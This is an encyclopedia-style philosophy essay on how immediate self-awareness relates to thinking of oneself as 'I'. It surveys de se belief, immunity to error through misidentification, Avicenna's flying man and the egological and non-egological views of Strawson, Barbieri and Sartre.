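# Self-awareness and self-consciousness: being aware of one's own existence versus thinking of oneself as "I"

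## Being aware of oneself and thinking "I"

In philosophy, self-consciousness is a conscious being's awareness of itself. The word covers two things. One is an awareness that, according to many philosophers, comes with every experience simply because somebody is having it. The other is the ability to think about oneself as oneself, which English speakers express with "I", "me" and "my". Philosophers have long asked how the two are related. Medieval philosophers argued over whether the mere presence of the mind is enough to make it aware of itself, and the topic became central to European philosophy after René Descartes made "I think" and "I exist" the foundation of knowledge in the seventeenth century. How the two are related bears on which animals and infants count as self-conscious, and on whether someone could lose every sense of self and still have experiences.

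A woman absorbed in a novel gets a sudden cramp in her right foot. For a moment she is aware of little besides the pain and the story, and she may shift her leg without looking up from the page. Then she puts the book down and thinks "I am in pain". Her foot hurt before she had that thought. A friend across the room could learn of the pain from her wince, but only she felt it. The thought, unlike the pain, applies the concept of pain to somebody. It can be true or false, and she can reason from it, for instance to the conclusion that she should stand up.

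The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* gives the example of someone who describes the pain in her foot. To describe it she has to reflect on it, and so takes up a perspective one step removed from the pain itself. Phenomenologists, philosophers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl who study experience as it is for the person living through it, hold that she was already aware of her pain in some undemanding way before she reflected on it. All sides agree that she was in pain, but they dispute whether feeling it already included an awareness of the experience, of herself, or of neither.

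### Thoughts about oneself as oneself

The thought "I am in pain" is about the person thinking it, but many thoughts are about their thinker without being "I"-thoughts. Ernst Mach, the Viennese physicist and philosopher, once boarded an omnibus after a tiring night on the train, saw a man getting in at the far end, and wondered what shabby schoolmaster that was. He was looking at his own reflection in a large mirror, so his thought was about himself, though he didn't realize it.

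Mach had a belief about the right man, and perhaps an accurate one. Philosophers call such a belief *de re*, meaning that it is about a particular thing, however the believer picks that thing out. He lacked a belief *de se*, which is about oneself as oneself and not merely about someone who happens to be oneself. His seeing the figure in the mirror was part of his own stream of experience, so he had whatever awareness of itself comes with seeing. But having both that awareness and a belief that was in fact about him did not amount to thinking "I look shabby."

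Ordinary reports of belief don't show this difference. In 1966, Hector-Neri Castañeda pointed out that "Jane believes that she is rich" has two readings (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Consciousness*, 2017). Jane may believe that a certain woman is rich without realizing that she is that woman, or she may believe what she would express as "I am rich". Castañeda wrote "she\*" for the second reading, and most philosophers now write "she herself" or "he himself". In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Oedipus knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate long before he knew that he himself would. Perry's *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) retells Castañeda's own example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. The soldier could learn every fact in the archives about the hero and still not believe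 that he himself was the hero.

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives the best-known example of why thinking "I" matters beyond grammar. Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He then stopped and straightened it. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and this seems to explain why he stopped.

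Perry argues that the "I" in his new belief is not shorthand for a name or a description. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had believed "I am de Gaulle", learning that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well. Descriptions have the same problem. If he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he still needs the belief that he himself is that philosopher. And if he has forgotten that he shaved and went to a different shop, the description doesn't fit him, though "I am making a mess" remains true. Perry also imagines a mirror in the shop. If he saw the messy shopper reflected at the end of the aisle, pointed and said "he is making a mess", he would be speaking truly of himself, as Mach was, but he would speed up rather than stop.

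Perry distinguished what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it, rather than concluding that there are private facts only he can grasp. Another shopper could share the belief that John Perry was making a mess, and could also be in the state that people express with "I am making a mess". But if she were in that state, her belief would be about herself, whereas Perry's is about Perry. David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who each know every true proposition about their world but don't know which of the two gods they are. Since no proposition is left for them to learn, Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, which makes all belief *de se*.

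Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked this line of thought in 2013. They argue that explanations of action are always sensitive to how the agent thinks of things, and that "I" is one more instance. For example, someone waiting for Jones at an airport will wave to a man only if she believes that he is Jones, but nobody infers that the name "Jones" has a deep connection with action. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are, in the sense he intended. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that "I" has no special tie to action, the notion of a *de se* thought can survive, because Mach's belief before he noticed the mirror still differs from his belief afterwards, if only in the way that a belief about "that man" differs from a belief about "Jones".

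### Right about the pain, wrong about whose it is

Mach could misidentify the man in the mirror, which raises the question of whether the reader could make the same sort of mistake about her cramp. The usual starting point is a passage in the Blue Book, which Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s. Wittgenstein distinguishes the use of "I" as object, as in "My arm is broken" and "I have a bump on my forehead", from its use as subject, as in "I see so-and-so", "I think it will rain" and "I have toothache". After an accident, a man might see his neighbour's broken arm and take it for his own. He might also see a bump in a mirror and take another man's forehead for his. Having toothache doesn't involve recognising anyone, and Wittgenstein calls the question "are you sure that it's you who have pains?" nonsensical. He compares the two cases to a game of pinball. Misidentifying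 the arm is like failing to score, which is a normal part of the game, whereas a mistake about who has the toothache would be like the balls failing to appear after the player has put a penny in the slot, which the rules don't provide for.

Sydney Shoemaker turned this into a definition in 1968. An error of misidentification occurs when someone knows that *a* is F and judges that *b* is F because she wrongly believes that *a* is *b*. The judgement "I am F" has immunity to error through misidentification, relative to certain grounds, when nobody could know on those grounds that some *a* is F and judge herself to be F only because she mistook *a* for herself. Someone who judges on such grounds cannot be right about the state and wrong only about whose it is.

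Whether a statement about oneself is immune to error through misidentification depends on the speaker's grounds as well as the sentence. "I am jealous" is immune when the speaker bases it on introspection, but not when she has overheard her analyst say "Smith is jealous" and wrongly supposes that he meant her. An immune statement can still be false. Someone might mistake intense cold for pain and wrongly say "I am in pain" without confusing herself with another person.

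James Pryor made a stricter version prominent in 1999. On this version, a judgement that *a* is F is immune when nothing could undercut the evidence that *a* is F without also undercutting the evidence that *someone* is F. A philosopher might hold that memory never puts a person in a position to know of any particular other person that he did something, but can leave her knowing that somebody did it. On that view, "I did it", judged from such a memory, would pass Shoemaker's test and fail Pryor's. The two tests hardly differ for a headache or a cramp, and most philosophers expect "I am in pain" to pass both.

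Wittgenstein's role in this is less certain than the textbooks suggest. Rachael Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that the immunity thesis is not in his work. She reads the contrast he draws between recognising and not recognising a person as a temptation he is warning against. *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* defends the standard reading, which fits the text better. Wittgenstein rephrases the point about error in the words he would "rather" use, and he gives no sign of where a tempting error would end and his correction begin. He does go on to a stranger idea, that "I have pain" is no more a statement about a particular person than a moan is, but one can accept the immunity thesis without accepting that idea.

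Immunity to error through misidentification is a feature of judgements such as "I am in pain", and it is unclear what it shows about the pain itself. Perhaps a person's cramp already feels like *hers*, so she doesn't need to identify whose it is. Or introspection may only give her access to her own pains. In that case she could not be wrong about whose pain it was, even if nothing in the pain indicated an owner. Wittgenstein wrote that he could distinguish an intensity and a location in a pain, but no owner.

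### Three things a pain might make one aware of

If the pain does come with some self-awareness, there is still the question of what the reader is aware of. Writers on consciousness have used "for-me-ness", "me-ness", "mineness" and a dozen similar terms interchangeably. In 2017, Marie Guillot distinguished three of them. For-me-ness is the special awareness the reader has of her pain just by having it. Me-ness is her awareness of herself in having the pain. Mineness is her awareness of the pain as her own.

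When someone sees a table, the table appears to her, but it doesn't obviously follow that she appears to herself. Guillot suspects that people overlook the same gap in the case of pain. She concludes, according to *Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness*, that none of the three notions entails another without substantive further assumptions.

### Unsettled words

Writers also use the labels for the larger distinction inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry opens by equating "self-conscious" with "self-aware". Its phenomenological entry, by Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, also uses the two nouns interchangeably, and applies them to any creature that feels anything, including many animals. Manfred Frank, a German philosopher of consciousness, distinguishes both from "self-knowledge". Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he reserves "self-awareness" for the immediate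 kind and "self-knowledge" for the kind that requires concepts and an "I". German makes this easier because it has separate verbs for being acquainted with something (*kennen*) and recognising it (*erkennen*). In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, Oedipus gained genuine self-awareness when he learned that he himself was doomed, which Frank would call self-knowledge. So whether "dogs are self-aware" is close to a truism or a bold conjecture can depend on how the author uses the term.

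Two terms with fewer competing meanings avoid the problem. *Immediate self-awareness* is the awareness that a subject or an experience has of itself without attention, concepts or inference. The term therefore leaves open whether the cramp makes the reader aware of herself or only of the cramp. *Self-attribution*, which is always *de se*, is a thought in which someone ascribes a state to herself as herself, typically with "I" or "my".

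*Reflection* is the act of making oneself or one's own experience the object of attention or thought. Whatever is present before any such act, and independently of it, is *pre-reflective*. Aron Gurwitsch introduced the terms *egological* and *non-egological* in the 1940s. On an egological view, immediate self-awareness includes awareness of the subject, while on a non-egological view it is awareness of the experience only. In Guillot's vocabulary, a philosopher who believes that pains have only for-me-ness holds a non-egological view, and one who adds me-ness or mineness holds an egological view.

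### Four meanings of "separate"

Philosophers who say that immediate self-awareness and self-attribution are separate may have any of four claims in mind.

1. They differ in concept. To say that the cramp involves immediate self-awareness is not to say that the reader thinks "I am in pain", just as to call a figure equilateral is not to call it equiangular, even though every triangle that is one is also the other.
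2. They differ in what they are awareness of. "I am in pain" is about a person, who has a foot and a name. The immediate awareness might be of the pain alone.
3. One can occur without the other. This splits into two claims. A dog with a hurt paw might have the immediate awareness and be unable to attribute anything to itself. Whether a creature could think "I" with no immediate self-awareness whatever is a harder question. (There may also be experience with neither. Reports of *ego dissolution*, a loss of the sense of self, usually under psychedelic drugs, have led some philosophers to think so.)
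4. Neither explains the other. A house rests on its foundations even though the foundations can exist without the house, so showing that dogs have only the immediate awareness would not show that human "I"-thoughts owe nothing to it. Conversely, two things that always occurred together might both be effects of something else.

People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another. The example of the dog does not show explanatory independence. A difference in object also does not show that the two kinds of awareness can occur separately, since a single experience might always include both.

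Almost everyone can accept the conceptual difference, since even denying that immediate self-awareness exists requires understanding what it would be. People disagree about whether it exists and how it relates to self-attribution. Many who believe in immediate self-awareness also think that self-attribution depends on it, often because of Shoemaker's argument that nobody could identify an object as herself without already knowing something about herself. Dieter Henrich is an exception. Around 1970, he proposed that "I"-thoughts and impersonal consciousness belong together in one structure, although neither derives from the other. Frank, who takes up much of Henrich's work, treats the impersonal awareness as basic.

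Zahavi's version adds the *minimal self*, which is only the first-personal way in which experiences appear. *Higher-order thought theory* reverses the usual order by holding that a state is conscious when one has a suitable thought that one is in that state. That thought represents the reader as being in pain, but it is normally unconscious, so it is not the thought she has when she puts her book down. The map below gives the typical form of each view, and individual philosophers depart from it. Indian philosophers defended positions in several rows of the map.

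| View | Different objects? | Can one occur without the other? | Does one explain the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject is directly aware of its own existence | No, both concern the subject | Immediate awareness can occur alone | Immediate awareness makes self-attribution possible |
| Consciousness is aware of itself without an "I" | Yes, the experience and the person | Immediate awareness can occur alone | Frank: immediate awareness is basic. Henrich, around 1970: neither derives from the other |
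| Every experience is given as mine | Partly, a minimal self and a whole person | Immediate awareness can occur alone | Immediate awareness is necessary for self-attribution but not sufficient |
| Self-consciousness begins with attributing states to oneself (higher-order thought version) | No, a thought about oneself does the work in both | No conscious pain without a suitable thought about oneself | The thought explains the awareness |
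| Ordinary experience contains no awareness of itself | There is only self-attribution | Self-attribution occurs alone | No, self-attribution needs some other explanation |

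## The view that each subject is directly aware of its own existence

Some philosophers think that when a person's foot cramps, she is aware of herself as well as of the pain. She doesn't need to think about herself or turn her attention inward, and she may know nothing about herself except that she exists. This is an egological view. One of its early defenders was Avicenna (Ibn Sīnā, 980–1037), a Persian philosopher and physician who wrote mainly in Arabic.

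### Avicenna's flying man

Avicenna is famous for a thought experiment that scholars now call the flying man. The best-known version closes the first chapter of *On the Soul*, part of his encyclopaedia *The Healing*. Peter Adamson and Fedor Benevich translate it in full in *The Thought Experimental Method* (2018).

Avicenna asks each reader to suppose that God has just created him, all at once and fully developed. The reader hovers in the air or in a void, with no breeze pressing on his skin. He can't see anything outside himself, his limbs don't touch one another, and he has no memories. Avicenna thinks that the reader would still have no doubt that he exists. He would affirm this without affirming that he has limbs, a heart or a brain, or even any length, width or depth. If he managed to imagine a hand, he wouldn't imagine it as a part of himself. Avicenna then adds the general principle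 that what someone affirms is distinct from what he doesn't affirm, and concludes that the soul is distinct from the body.

Avicenna claims that the flying man would be aware of himself, and that the self he is aware of is not a body. Inferring the second claim from the first looks like a well-known fallacy. When Mach boarded the omnibus, he knew that he existed and knew nothing about the shabby man at the far end, but that man was Mach. Similarly, the flying man might be a body, or part of one, without knowing it.

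Adamson and Benevich argue that Avicenna has an answer in his theory of essences. In his works on logic he holds that someone who grasps what a thing is can't deny the features that make it what it is, once he considers them. Anyone who understands what a triangle is will agree that it has three sides. But he can think of a triangle without thinking of its sides as equal, so equal sides aren't part of a triangle's essence. If the flying man grasps the essence of his soul without any thought of a body, then a connection with a body isn't part of that essence. On this reading Avicenna is correcting Aristotle, who defined the soul by its relation to a living body. His conclusion is fairly narrow, since it allows that a soul may have a body, as a triangle may have equal sides.

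Jari Kaukua (2020), in *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time*, replies that this rescue gives the flying man too much knowledge. Avicenna has stripped him of everything he might perceive, imagine or think about, so it is hard to see how he could have an adequate concept of the human soul. He would know that he exists without knowing what he is. Part of the dispute is over the Arabic word *dhāt*, which can mean either "self" or "essence". Kaukua suggests that Avicenna, who labels the passage a *tanbīh* or "pointer", wants to draw attention to an awareness that people normally overlook. The proof that the soul is immaterial comes elsewhere, from arguments that don't involve self-awareness. Kaukua's reading seems better, because people are often certain that they exist without being able to define what they are.

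Whether the flying man would be aware of himself at all matters more to the question of what a cramp makes someone aware of. Avicenna doesn't argue in the passage that he would be, but expects a perceptive reader to agree. Many theologians of his time disagreed, because they held that nobody can be aware of himself without somehow being aware of his body. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, because even someone floating in a dark, silent tank has memories and can feel himself breathing.

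### Awareness, and awareness of awareness

Deborah Black's *Avicenna on Self-Awareness and Knowing that One Knows* (2008) points out that the flying man, even if everyone accepted it, would not establish all that Avicenna claims. The man lacks only what comes through the senses, whereas Avicenna thinks that self-awareness comes before awareness of anything else, including the objects of pure thought. He argues for this in the *Notes*, a late collection of remarks that his students compiled, by asking how he could know "I did this" unless he was already aware of himself. He calls this kind of reasoning evidence rather than a demonstration. It is fair evidence about self-attributions such as "I did this", but weaker evidence about the cramp, because the woman who shifts her leg without looking up from her novel isn't yet judging that anyone did anything.

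Black calls the self-awareness that Avicenna describes *primitive self-awareness*. The soul has it from the first moment of its existence and never loses it. Nothing outside the soul causes it, and the soul needs no instrument for it, whereas it needs eyes to see. Avicenna even writes that our awareness of ourselves is our very existence. A person acquires awareness *that* she is aware only through an act of the intellect, so she has it at some times and not at others. Primitive self-awareness is therefore pre-reflective, while awareness of awareness is a kind of reflection. In a passage that Kaukua translates in *Avicenna on Subjectivity* (2007), Avicenna adds that all animals have primitive self-awareness.

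The distinction allows Avicenna to hold that people are aware of themselves even when they are asleep or drunk. He answers doubts about sleepers by saying that a dreamer acts on images much as he acts on visible things when awake, and is aware that he is the one acting. If he has forgotten the dream by morning, he has forgotten that awareness too, but it doesn't follow that he never had it. Kaukua takes the claim to cover dreamless sleep as well. A man may wake with no memory of the past few hours, but for Kaukua he may still have been aware of himself during them. Adamson (2015), in a review of Kaukua's later book *Self-Awareness in Islamic Philosophy*, objects that the burden of proof is on Avicenna. That seems fair. The gap in memory is no evidence either way, because a sleeper could wake with it whether or not he had been aware of himself all night.

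It is also unclear whether primitive self-awareness is supposed to feel like anything. Black takes it to lie below consciousness most of the time. She compares it to the principle of contradiction, which people rely on whenever they think but rarely think about. If she is right, Avicenna isn't making a claim about what a cramp feels like. Kaukua instead identifies primitive self-awareness with the first-personal character of all human experience, and his 2015 book describes Avicenna's concept as one of "pure first-personality". The remarks on sleep fit Black's reading better, since dreamless sleep doesn't seem to have any character, first-personal or otherwise.

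Avicenna's critic al-Ghazālī (1058–1111) thought that people can lose themselves completely in an object. He argued that if knowing something always required a further act of knowing that one knows it, the series would never end. He therefore held that the series stops at something a person knows without being aware of knowing it, as when someone is so absorbed in the colour black that he does not notice that he knows it. Averroes (1126–1198) answered that knowing that one knows is not a further act, so there is no such series to stop. Al-Ghazālī would presumably say that the woman with the novel had lost herself in the story, and Averroes that she could not have followed it without some knowledge of herself.

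Avicenna says little about what the soul is aware of when it is aware of itself, beyond its own individual existence. The object of this awareness can't be what all human beings have in common, because the concept "human" fits everyone else equally well. It can't be the parts of the body, because people knew they existed long before anyone dissected a corpse and found a heart or a brain. Black notices that the same reasoning applies to an immaterial soul, since materialists are aware of themselves without being aware that they are immaterial. People therefore can't learn from self-awareness alone whether the self is a body or a soul. Some of Avicenna's successors made a similar point. According to Adamson, Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī denied that self-awareness could show the soul to be a substance, and Suhrawardī wrote that in being aware of himself he was not aware of any "thingness".

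### That I am, and what I am

The flying man became popular with Latin readers. Therese Scarpelli Cory describes how, by the middle of the thirteenth century, many of them assumed that the soul constantly knows itself, though not consciously. Aristotle's medieval commentators, by contrast, concluded from his work that the mind becomes aware of itself only by knowing other things.

Thomas Aquinas distinguished between awareness *that* one exists and awareness of *what* one is, meaning the nature of the mind. For the first, he wrote, "the mere presence of the mind suffices", but the second depends on knowing other things first. This distinction explains how someone can be certain that she exists while being mistaken in nearly everything else she believes about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Aquinas's view as a synthesis of the two traditions. But in the *Summa Theologiae*,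 Socrates perceives that he has a mind because he perceives himself understanding something. If the mind must be active before it can notice itself, Aquinas may have less in common with Avicenna than "mere presence" suggests.

René Descartes relied on this certainty. In the *Meditations* (1641) he wrote that "I am, I exist" is necessarily true whenever he puts it forward or conceives it in his mind, and elsewhere he wrote "I think, therefore I am" (*cogito ergo sum*). Scholars disagree about whether he inferred his existence or grasped it directly. If he inferred it from "I am thinking", he still needs to explain how he knew that the thinking was *his*. If he grasped it directly, he seems to have had the sort of awareness that Avicenna described. But the cogito is a self-attribution, a thought that Descartes had to form deliberately. Its certainty may come entirely from the fact that nobody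 can think "I exist" without existing. So he could be right about the cogito even if people aren't aware of themselves until they have such a thought.

John Locke wrote in his *Essay* that whenever we sense, reason or think, we are "conscious to ourselves of our own Being". He called this intuitive knowledge and "an internal infallible Perception that we are". The woman's cramp is a sensation, so for Locke it would make her aware that she exists, whether or not she went on to think so. He seems to have expected readers to recognise this in their own case, much as Avicenna did.

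### Hume's search and Lichtenberg's "it thinks"

David Hume did not find this direct awareness in himself. In the *Treatise* (1739–40) he reported that whenever he looked into what he called himself, he stumbled on some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, and could never "observe anything but the perception". He thought that every genuine idea derives from something one has perceived, so, having found no perception of an owner of these perceptions, he concluded that our idea of the self is only the idea of a "heap or collection" of them.

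Hume, however, was looking for himself, and looking is an act of reflection. A defender of Locke can reply that a subject isn't the kind of thing one can find by searching. Wittgenstein later compared the self to an eye, which sees but doesn't see itself. Immanuel Kant also denied that anyone perceives the self as an object, though he gave the thought "I think" a central role. The reply to Hume is legitimate, but if failing to find oneself by looking inward doesn't count against Locke's view, then looking inward can't confirm it either.

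Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer of aphorisms, raised a different problem when he remarked that one should say "it thinks", as one says "it is lightning" (in German, *es blitzt*). Nobody supposes that there is an "it" that does the lightning. On Lichtenberg's view, Descartes could be certain that thinking was going on, but not that somebody was doing it. Likewise, the flying man may be entitled to conclude only that there is some awareness.

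Answering both Hume and Lichtenberg requires showing, without relying on introspection, that being aware of an experience amounts to being aware of a subject. Galen Strawson and Alberto Barbieri have both tried to do this.

### Strawson's argument from properties

Strawson (2022), in *Self-awareness*, begins by answering Lichtenberg. Every experience is an experience *for* someone or something. If there is a pain that hurts, something has it, and Strawson calls whatever has it the subject. He follows Shoemaker in saying that an experiencing involves a subject as intimately as the bending of a branch involves a branch. Lichtenberg's sympathisers may suspect that the noun "subject" implies a thing, where "subjectivity" would not. Strawson replies that his use of the word doesn't imply this. The subject may last no longer than the experience and needn't be anything over and above it. He thinks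 Hume could accept subjects of this kind, and so could Buddhists who believe only in momentary events.

This answers Lichtenberg but concedes much of what he wanted. Most readers take Descartes to have claimed much more than the existence of a thinker that may vanish with its thought, though Strawson believes that Descartes held something close to Strawson's own view.

With the subject understood in this way, the main argument goes as follows.

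1. When a subject has a certain experience, having that experience is a property of the subject.
2. In having that property, the subject experiences the property.
3. To experience a property that a thing currently has is to experience the thing.
4. So in every experience, the subject experiences itself.

Strawson adds that experience is a mental property, so the subject experiences itself in its "specifically mental being", not as something with fingers or a tail. For example, while the woman has the cramp, being in pain is one of her properties. She can't be in pain without feeling it, and in feeling one of her properties she is aware of herself.

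Critics are most likely to object to the second premise. They may ask why people would experience their experiencing when they don't dance their dancing. Strawson answers that experience is special, because to have an experience simply is to experience having it. This involves no introspection, and a newborn baby or a sea snail would do it as well as an adult, provided there is something it is like to be one. He also denies that there is a troublesome regress, in which a subject experiences her experiencing of her experiencing, and so on, because he thinks these are all descriptions of a single state. Averroes gave al-Ghazālī a similar answer.

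Since sea snails can't think of themselves as themselves, Strawson denies that this basic awareness includes any "me-ness" or "mineness". By "me-ness" he means apprehending the subject as oneself, and by "mineness" apprehending the experience as one's own. The snail is aware of itself without being aware that what it is aware of is itself. Guillot uses "me-ness" more broadly, for a subject's awareness of herself in having an experience, and Strawson accepts me-ness in that sense. His position is therefore egological, even though he rejects two terms that egological philosophers often use. On his view, nobody could lose basic self-awareness and remain conscious, so someone who reports ego dissolution must have lost something richer.

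He adds that in this kind of awareness no one can be wrong about who she is, because the only subject she could encounter is herself. He thinks even mistakes with mirrors depend on this. If Mach thought the man in the mirror was somebody else, he meant somebody other than *himself*, and he had no trouble picking himself out for the comparison. But that may be because the word "I" refers to whoever uses it, so the example doesn't obviously show that Mach was aware of himself before he used the word.

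The third premise takes the argument from the pain to the woman, but Strawson says little to support it when he introduces it. Later he asks whether the subject is really given in experience, and answers that it is, "in one unshiftable sense". The pain is present to her and is at that moment part of what she is, so part of her is present to her. This conclusion is hard to deny, but weak. Strawson imagines the objection that a very simple creature's experience might contain only redness. "Fine", he says, because the creature would still be aware of itself in having the experience. Its self-awareness therefore needn't add anything to the redness, so Hume could accept the conclusion without having missed anything in his search for the self.

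Strawson uses a thin notion of a subject, on which the whole being of the subject is ultimately identical with the whole being of the experience. He also treats the claim that every episode of awareness is aware of itself as a variant of the claim that every subject is aware of itself. Someone with a non-egological view already believes that experiences involve awareness of themselves. If the subject and the experience are identical, she can accept Strawson's conclusion as her own view in different words.

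If the subject is something more than the experience, such as a human being, the third premise is open to counterexamples. Robert Howell gives one involving a cat called Merlin. Someone who hears Merlin meow is aware of something that belongs to the cat. But if she does not know that cats meow, or that a cat is nearby, it would be strange to say that she is aware of Merlin in more than a very weak sense.

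### Barbieri's argument from facts

Barbieri (2025), in *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, tries to avoid the problem of the cat and to reach a stronger conclusion than Strawson's. He argues that the subject is present in a way that contributes to what the experience is like. He believes that he finds himself in his own experience when he attends to it, but he admits that an opponent can deny finding any such thing and that nobody knows how to settle the disagreement. He doesn't think the existence of "I"-thoughts settles it either, because philosophers on both sides explain "I"-thoughts by appeal to immediate self-awareness.

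He starts instead from David Rosenthal's suggestion that nobody can be aware of a particular mental state without being aware of whoever is in it. The woman is aware of a particular pain, not of pain in general, so this would apply to her. Uriah Kriegel doubted the suggestion, because it might be true of *thinking* about a particular pain but needn't be true of an awareness that is more like perception. Barbieri agrees that Rosenthal gave no independent reason for his claim, and looks for one in the nature of mental states.

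Barbieri uses Michael Thau's distinction between two kinds of state. A tomato's state of being red is just the tomato's being red, not a second thing alongside it. A state of a computing machine, by contrast, is a part of the machine or the condition of a part. Barbieri thinks pains and beliefs are like the tomato's being red, although philosophers often write as though they were like the machine's states, items inside a person that make her feel or believe something. On his view, a pain is a fact-like thing made up of a subject, a mental property and a time. His argument then has four steps.

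1. Immediate self-awareness includes awareness of one's particular mental state, as non-egological philosophers agree.
2. A particular mental state is a subject's having a mental property at a time.
3. The subject is therefore one of the constituents of the state.
4. So immediate self-awareness includes awareness of the subject.

Barbieri supports the second step mainly by shifting the burden of proof. He argues that everyone agrees that people have mental properties, and that it takes a further argument to show that there are also inner items that have them. He adds that philosophers who believe in such items have to say that a person is conscious because something inside her is conscious. This fits badly with the idea, common among believers in immediate self-awareness, that a state is conscious because its subject is aware of it. It also conflicts with the ordinary use of the word "conscious",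 which applies to people and animals and not to their parts. He concedes that these points are not a direct argument.

Howell objects that metaphysics is a poor guide to experience. Even if a pain is a property of the person who feels it, she might be aware of the pain without being aware of herself, as someone may hear a meow without being aware of the cat. Barbieri replies that he regards pains as facts rather than properties. On his view, someone may be aware of a property without being aware of its owner, because a property is something over and above the thing that has it. But a fact is nothing over and above its constituents, so he thinks it makes little sense to say that someone is aware of a fact but not of its constituents.

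In another of Howell's examples, someone perceives the sun's rising before dawn without perceiving the sun, by seeing the eastern sky grow brighter. Barbieri answers that this is awareness of a cause through its effect. Someone who didn't know what brightens the sky wouldn't be aware of the sunrise at all. Immediate self-awareness involves no inference, so the example doesn't apply to it.

Barbieri is right about the sunrise, but his principle about facts seems too strong. On his account, the time of the woman's pain is one of its constituents. If she can't be aware of a fact without being aware of everything that makes it up, her cramp must make her aware of the time as well as of herself. Perhaps it does, since pains feel as though they are happening now. But whether a newborn's pain includes an awareness of time seems to depend on what newborns are like, and a theory of what states are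 probably can't settle that.

A person can also be aware of a constituent of a fact in more than one way. When Mach saw the shabby man on the omnibus, he was aware of a fact that had Mach as a constituent, and in one sense he was aware of Mach, but he didn't appear to himself as himself. Seeing oneself in a mirror is not immediate self-awareness, and Barbieri doesn't need the cramp to make the woman aware of herself in the way an "I"-thought would. But he does need her to make a difference to what the cramp is like, and this doesn't follow from her being part of the fact.

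A non-egological philosopher could also accept Barbieri's account of mental states but reject his first step, by saying that the woman is immediately aware only of the painfulness and not of the whole fact of her being in pain. Donnchadh O'Conaill has suggested that "Now it is painful" expresses the content of such an awareness better than "A feeling of pain is now occurring". Barbieri objects that sentences like "Now it is painful" describe the things we experience and not our experiences, so they can't express an awareness of experience. This objection is plausible for "Now it looks red", which seems to be about a tomato, but less plausible for pain, because it is doubtful that the foot would be painful if nobody felt it. To rule out O'Conaill's description, Barbieri would need independent evidence that the woman herself makes a difference to what the cramp is like, but the only such evidence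 he mentions comes from the introspective reports that he thinks have led to a stalemate.

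## The view that consciousness is aware of itself without an "I"

On a non-egological view, a sentence like "Now it is painful," which doesn't mention anyone, describes the reader's cramp better than "I am in pain" does. The "I" comes in only when she puts her book down and thinks about herself. Some Buddhist philosophers held a view of this kind many centuries ago. Its best-known European defender is Jean-Paul Sartre, who published an essay on it in 1937, later translated into English as *The Transcendence of the Ego* (Sartre, 1957).

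### Reading a novel and running for a streetcar

Sartre was arguing against Edmund Husserl, whose work he otherwise admired. Early in his career Husserl had recognised no ego apart from the ordinary person, but he later decided that an "I" stands behind every experience. Philosophers usually held that such an "I" ties a person's experiences together and keeps them separate from other people's. Sartre replied that neither requires an "I". Someone who adds two and two on a thousand occasions thinks of the same sum every time, and the sum connects the thoughts. Each moment of experience also retains the moments just before it, as Husserl had explained without an "I" in his work on time. Sartre also thought that each stream of consciousness is separate from every other by its own nature.

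Immanuel Kant wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, meaning her perceptions and thoughts. Sartre agreed, but stressed the words "must be able to". The woman with the novel must be able to think of the cramp as hers, and it doesn't follow that she does so while she is reading.

To find out what such moments are like, Sartre recalled having just been absorbed in a book. He tried to remember the lines he had read and the circumstances in which he read them. He kept his attention on what he had been conscious of, because turning his earlier consciousness into an object would have been reflection. He found consciousness of the book and its heroes, "but the I was not inhabiting this consciousness". Similarly, when he runs for a streetcar, there is consciousness of the "streetcar-having-to-be-overtaken" but not of a runner. When he pities Peter and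 goes to help him, he is conscious of Peter as someone who has to be helped. Only if he reflects can he admire his own helpfulness, or want to be rid of the distress that Peter's suffering causes him.

Sartre holds that consciousness is always aware of itself in being aware of something else. A reader is aware of reading, but only the book is an object for the reader's consciousness, so Sartre calls its awareness of itself "non-positional". In later writings he marked the difference with brackets, as *conscience (de) soi*, or "consciousness (of) self". The "of" is grammatically necessary, but he bracketed it because it wrongly suggests one thing directed at another. "Consciousness of self is not dual", he wrote in *Being and Nothingness* (1943; quoted in Preyer 2023, *The Heidelberg School*). The word "self" can mislead too. Here it refers back to the consciousness, as "itself" refers back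 to the cat in "the cat is washing itself", and doesn't name an owner inside it.

### What the reader's memory can show

Sartre saw an obvious objection to this view. Someone who reflects on a present thought can be certain of what she finds, and she always finds an "I". His evidence that there was no "I" beforehand comes from memory, which is fallible. He replied that the two don't conflict, since everyone agrees that an "I" appears once a person reflects. Reflection shows only the present experience, so it can't settle whether an "I" was there earlier. His opponents therefore have to rely on memory too, on recollections such as "I was reading". These are just as fallible as his, and they have the further defect of involving reflection, which even Husserl admitted changes an experience.

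This shows that "I was reading" is no better as evidence than Sartre's own recollection, but not that his recollection is good evidence. People remember mostly what they attended to. The woman may later remember the plot of her novel but not the pressure of the chair against her back, though she probably felt it. If she was aware of herself with as little attention, she might not remember that either. Manfred Frank, who shares much of Sartre's view, accepts the general point. In *Consciousness is not an object we can observe* he quotes Ned Block's remark that "one can be aware of what one is not attending to".

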